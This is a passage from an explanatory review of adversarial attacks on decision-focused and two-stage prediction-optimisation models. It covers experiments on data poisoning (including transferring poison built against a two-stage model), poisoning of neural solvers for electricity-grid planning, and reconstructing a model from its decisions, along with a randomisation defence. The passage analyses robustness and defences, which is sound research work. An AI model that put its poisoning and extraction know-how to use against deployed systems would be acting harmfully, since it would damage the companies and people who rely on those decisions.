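For a two-stage model, the training loss L is an ordinary prediction loss, so the attacker differentiates through the solver only once, at the end. For a decision-focused model, ∇L already contains the derivative of the solver's decision for every record, and the attacker must differentiate that derivative again at every training step. If training takes 1,000 passes through 250 records, one update of the poisoned data involves 250,000 solver calls, and small numerical errors can build up.

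Smooth problems pose another difficulty for the attacker, because the projection in Lee and colleagues' training gradient jumps when different constraints start to bind. The attacker can't foresee these jumps from the computed derivative, so a change to the poisoned data that looks promising may have an unexpected effect.

### What the poison did

Kinsey and colleagues tested the attacks on simulated quadratic problems, portfolios of 50 stocks, and a task that matches scientific papers by their citations. They also tried MetaPoison, a technique that works well against image classifiers. They built the poison against a simple network that predicts decisions directly, then tested it on the other models. It did little harm to the simple network and had no consistent effect on the others.

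Poisoned data designed for the two-stage model was considerably more effective on the simulated data. It also harmed the decision-focused model, though less consistently on portfolios. Designing poisoned data directly for the decision-focused model worked well only sometimes and took a lot of computing.

These difficulties don't make a decision-focused model safe, because an attacker can build the poison against a two-stage model, which is easier, and then use it on the decision-focused one. Allowing larger shifts often led to less harm. The best attack can't get weaker when larger shifts are allowed, because the smaller ones are still available, so the search must have missed better attacks. The measured damage therefore understates what a more capable attacker could do.

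On portfolios and citations, direct attacks harmed the decision-focused model more than the two-stage model. Kinsey attributes most of the difference on portfolios to the decision-focused model's better performance before the attack. Its unattacked objective value (higher is better) was between −0.094 and −0.005, compared with −0.65 to −0.32 for the two-stage model. A decision-focused model that started at −0.05 could lose 0.3 and still be within the two-stage model's unattacked range. On citations, the unattacked values were 2.65 to 4.59 for the decision-focused model and 2.37 to 2.90 for the two-stage model.

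So the decision-focused model may have lost more and still made better decisions. Each setting had only five random starts and the attacks varied in quality, so the experiments don't establish which kind of training is more robust to poisoning. They also didn't test defences. Zhang and colleagues' influence scores might help find planted records, but only if the company has enough records it knows are clean.

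### Recent attacks on other parts of the pipeline

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared the two kinds of training under equally strong attacks on inputs or training data. Recent work has looked at other weaknesses.

In *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality*, Agah, Li and Mohammadi (2025) poisoned the training data of neural networks that replace the solver in an electricity grid. The networks learn to map demand directly to a generation plan. The attack changed the recorded demand by up to 75 percent to make the networks plan for too much power.

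After the poisoning, all three network designs produced much more costly plans. The design that only penalizes broken constraints during training and the one that repairs its plans in a few steps also violated the grid's limits. The third design violated none because it converts every output into a feasible plan. An ordinary solver gives the same protection if the constraints are known and the model predicts only costs, so poisoning can make its decisions more expensive but not infeasible.

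Many attacks also require detailed knowledge of the model. *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lin and Liu, 2026) shows that an attacker may be able to reconstruct the model from its decisions alone. The attacker submits features, observes the decisions and looks for costs that would explain them. The most useful queries are close to a point where the decision changes, because they narrow down the possible costs most.

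For linear predictors, the full set of decisions can provably reveal the model up to a positive factor. This is true, for instance, of a knapsack problem where items can be split. It fails if the company can accept or reject each item independently, because the decisions then reveal only whether each item is worth taking. The unknown factor doesn't protect the company from an evasion attack on regret, since rescaling all the costs doesn't affect which inputs change the decision.

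Their defence returns a randomly altered decision when the predicted costs are close to a switching point. They prove that the added regret grows at most in proportion to the size of the zone where this happens, but they measure this regret with the model's own predicted costs. For the model that predicted 30 and 31 minutes when the true times were 30 and 50, choosing the other route appears to add 1 minute but actually adds 20. A company with an inaccurate decision-focused model would therefore need to measure the added regret with true costs.
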